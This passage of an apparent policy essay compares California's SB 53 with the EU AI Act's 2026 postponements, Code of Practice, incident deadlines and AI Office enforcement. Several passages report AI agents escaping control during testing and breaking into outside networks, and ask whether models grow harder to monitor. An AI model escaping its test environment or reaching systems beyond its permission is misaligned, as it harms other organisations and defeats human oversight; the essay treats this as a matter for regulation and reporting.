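Legal protection for candid reports is the most difficult. OpenAI had no legal duty to announce the break-in but did so anyway, and four months later the state sued it. Other companies might conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Aviation's rules offer a workable way to limit that protection. California could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it,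 but still hold the company liable for misleading the public and for any harm it caused.

Ziosi and colleagues focus on the choices California can make as it implements the existing law. The state has to decide which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort the incident information it receives. If OpenAI's framework had specified exactly what the company would publish, and when, there would have been much less to dispute about its risk tiers. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to increase the supply of qualified evaluators and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another now works at Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

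### Objections to wider reporting

Too many reports could make the important ones hard to find. Suppose five developers each had 80 incidents a year in which agents escaped control. A small office could read all 400 reports, about eight a week. If each developer also had to report 1,000 blocked attempts a week, the total would pass 260,000 a year, more than twice the number NASA receives from all of American aviation. A law could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system it has no permission to use, and offer a voluntary channel for less serious events.

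Companies also worry that incident reports might reveal trade secrets, such as how they train their models, or show where their security is weak. SB 53 handles this reasonably well by keeping the reports confidential, but the yearly summary is a problem because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a detailed account described. An account vague enough to prevent guessing would teach other companies little. The state could send technical lessons to the other developers privately and publish a shorter version.

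Some disclosure laws conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Courts more readily uphold laws that require plain facts about a product. A requirement to report confidentially that an agent entered another company's network on a certain date should be fairly safe from challenge. A duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, though SB 53 reduces the danger by letting companies choose what their frameworks promise.

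Developers have a fair complaint about differing state laws. Different deadlines are the smallest problem, since a company can meet the shortest one and send the same report everywhere. Conflicting definitions would be a bigger burden, because lawyers would have to examine each event under each law. SB 53 partly addresses the duplication by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of California's, if the federal one is at least as strict. Congress could therefore spare developers much of the extra work without lowering California's standard, but it has not yet passed any of the federal bills.

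## The European Union's AI Act and its moving deadlines

California's legislators would have to pass a new law to tighten SB 53, but the European Union wrote later steps into the AI Act from the start. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect on fixed dates over the following years. The rules become stricter on each date, regardless of what companies have reported in the meantime. In July 2026, six days before the biggest step was due, a new law postponed it by sixteen months.

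### What happened to each date

The act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" uses but requires companies to manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties.

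| Rule | Original date | Date now | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight bans | February 2025 | Same | On time |
| Staff must understand the AI they use | February 2025 | Same | On time, softened in July 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Same | On time |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Same | On time |
| Chatbots must identify themselves; labels on deepfakes | August 2026 | Same | On time |
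| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale | Partly postponed |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | Postponed 16 months |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | Postponed 12 months |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | None | December 2026 | Added |

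The postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also loosened some rules permanently. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support staff learning. Most of the act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, though the Commission, the EU's executive, must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

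But the Omnibus tightened enforcement. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act, sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that defy its orders.

The new ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company breaks it by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Lawmakers added it after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children around the turn of the year.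 The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

### The case for delay, and against

The Commission's main argument for the delay was that companies could not tell how to comply. The act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to fill in the details. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirement. The standards, the official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were all late. The Omnibus concludes that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

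This is a fair reason for some delay, since a company that guessed wrong might have had to redo its work. But public bodies caused much of the problem. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on high-risk systems, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on the current dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. That was wise, because companies help write the standards, and under the original plan they could have delayed their own duties by working slowly.

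More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider Omnibus package when the Commission was preparing it, calling it a rollback of digital rights. The delay's effects can last well beyond sixteen months, which strengthens their case against it, because the act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. A company that starts selling CV-sorting software in November 2027 can go on selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply at once. Under the old timetable, both would have had to comply from the day they launched. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

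The Omnibus states that it does not reduce the level of protection, but that claim is hard to reconcile with an exemption that now covers every system launched during the delay.

### Reports to the AI Office

The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can change this figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas California's department can only recommend a change.

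The act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting, in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, as Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter works like this:

1. The company writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and says which it will accept, and gives it to the AI Office.
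2. It assesses each new model before release, and again before major updates. It normally has to involve independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where it can't find anyone qualified.
3. It sends the AI Office a model report describing the risks it found and what it did about them. The report is due before the model goes on the EU market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI.
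4. It tracks and reports serious incidents.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. But the chapter lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as California does. A company also does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve its model report before releasing the model.

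The Code's main advantage over California's law is that the regulator receives much more than the public does. The AI Office is supposed to get model reports without commercial redactions, so it can check a company's reasoning without making the company's secrets public. Companies have to publish at most a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The quality of the record therefore depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to read it critically.

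For incidents, the Code sets deadlines that run from the time a company learns its model was involved:

| What the model caused, or may have caused | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies must send updates while an incident is unresolved. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason to stay silent, but it does not give companies the kind of immunity that pilots get from filing reports with NASA.

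A cybersecurity breach counts as a reportable incident under the AI Act even if nobody is hurt. This is the most important difference from SB 53, under which California officials saw no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI notified the EU, and a Commission official said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents before they became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

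### Companies that did not sign

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese developer is on the list, although the best openly available models are Chinese.

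A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them, with more paperwork and less certainty about what the AI Office will accept. Signing does not fully protect a company, because the Code does not create a legal presumption that signatories comply. The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which would have been one way to make the Code a firmer rule.

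A provider of a general-purpose model that breaches these duties, whether or not it is a signatory, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### Four months of enforcement

For a year, companies had duties that nobody could enforce, because the Commission could not investigate them, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The delay in enforcement mattered in spring 2026, when EU officials wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson could only promise to secure access, if needed, once the powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

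The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties.

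In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes what the Commission wanted to know by November:

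- How many incidents were there, and where did they affect the EU?
- How have the companies changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices?
- Are new models becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest?

The answer to the first question should show whether the Commission has heard about all of the more than 80 cases that OpenAI disclosed to California's attorney general.

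The Commission may not be able to do much with the answers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape from a test. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that stem from development. The Commission's case would be stronger if the escaped models, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe. The Commission declined to say which versions were available there, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall", 2026).

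In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December it had not publicly used any of these powers or fined a developer under the act. Four months is a short time for such a case, and a rushed decision that a court overturned would weaken the law, but the most capable models can change a good deal in that time.

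Part of the procedure is also unfinished. In November the Commission was still consulting on draft rules for cases against AI systems, not the underlying models. The rules cover companies' access to the case file and time limits for bringing a case. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports them but asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. Without that protection, a supplier or customer might keep quiet for fear of losing business.

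Staffing is a more basic problem. The AI Office was due to gain 38 people to monitor companies, according to Fortune (2026), and it can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. By comparison, the NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every American nuclear site. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the power to evaluate models itself, but it is not required to re-check a sample of model reports, the way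 a sample of pollution audits was re-checked in the Gujarat experiment.

The act also does little to spread what the AI Office learns. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

### Dates compared with evidence

The best feature of a fixed timetable is that the rules get stricter even if nobody acts. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and twelve days later the Commission could enforce duties that lawmakers had agreed on more than two years earlier. If the EU had waited for such an incident before drafting a law, companies would probably have had no binding duties until 2028 or later. Even Gujarat's well-tested audit reform took three years from approval to practice.

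Fixed dates also avoid the ratchet effect, because the next step arrives on the same day with the same content whatever a company reports.

The Act's rules don't depend on results, which is also their main weakness. Lawmakers settled the text before AI agents were breaking into other companies' networks, so they wrote an exemption for testing that may now cover one of the most dangerous things a developer does. They also chose dates without knowing when the standards would be ready. A rule that tightened only in response to evidence would have suited the problem better, though it might have come much too late.

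Postponing the high-risk duties required the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states, which took less than eight months, so the obstacle to loosening the law was real but modest. Now that they have moved the date once, it will be harder to convince companies that the new one will hold. Suppose a company can spend €1 million now to be ready on time, but would have to spend another €500,000 on changes if lawmakers postponed the duties and rewrote the standards. If it waits, it will spend €1 million if the duties are postponed, or €1.4 million in a last-minute rush if the date holds. Waiting is cheaper on average if the company puts the chance of another postponement above about 44%. If many companies wait, lawmakers will hear in 2027 that industry is not ready, the same argument that persuaded them in 2026.

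The EU could combine the two approaches by keeping the dates and using evidence to decide what each step contains. The nearest opportunity is the review of the Code of Practice. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, according to Dastra, a compliance software company, so the first review is due by about July 2027. By then the office should have nearly two years of model reports and the developers' answers about the 2026 break-ins. It could use them to demand closer monitoring of agents during tests, although companies could decline to sign the stricter Code.
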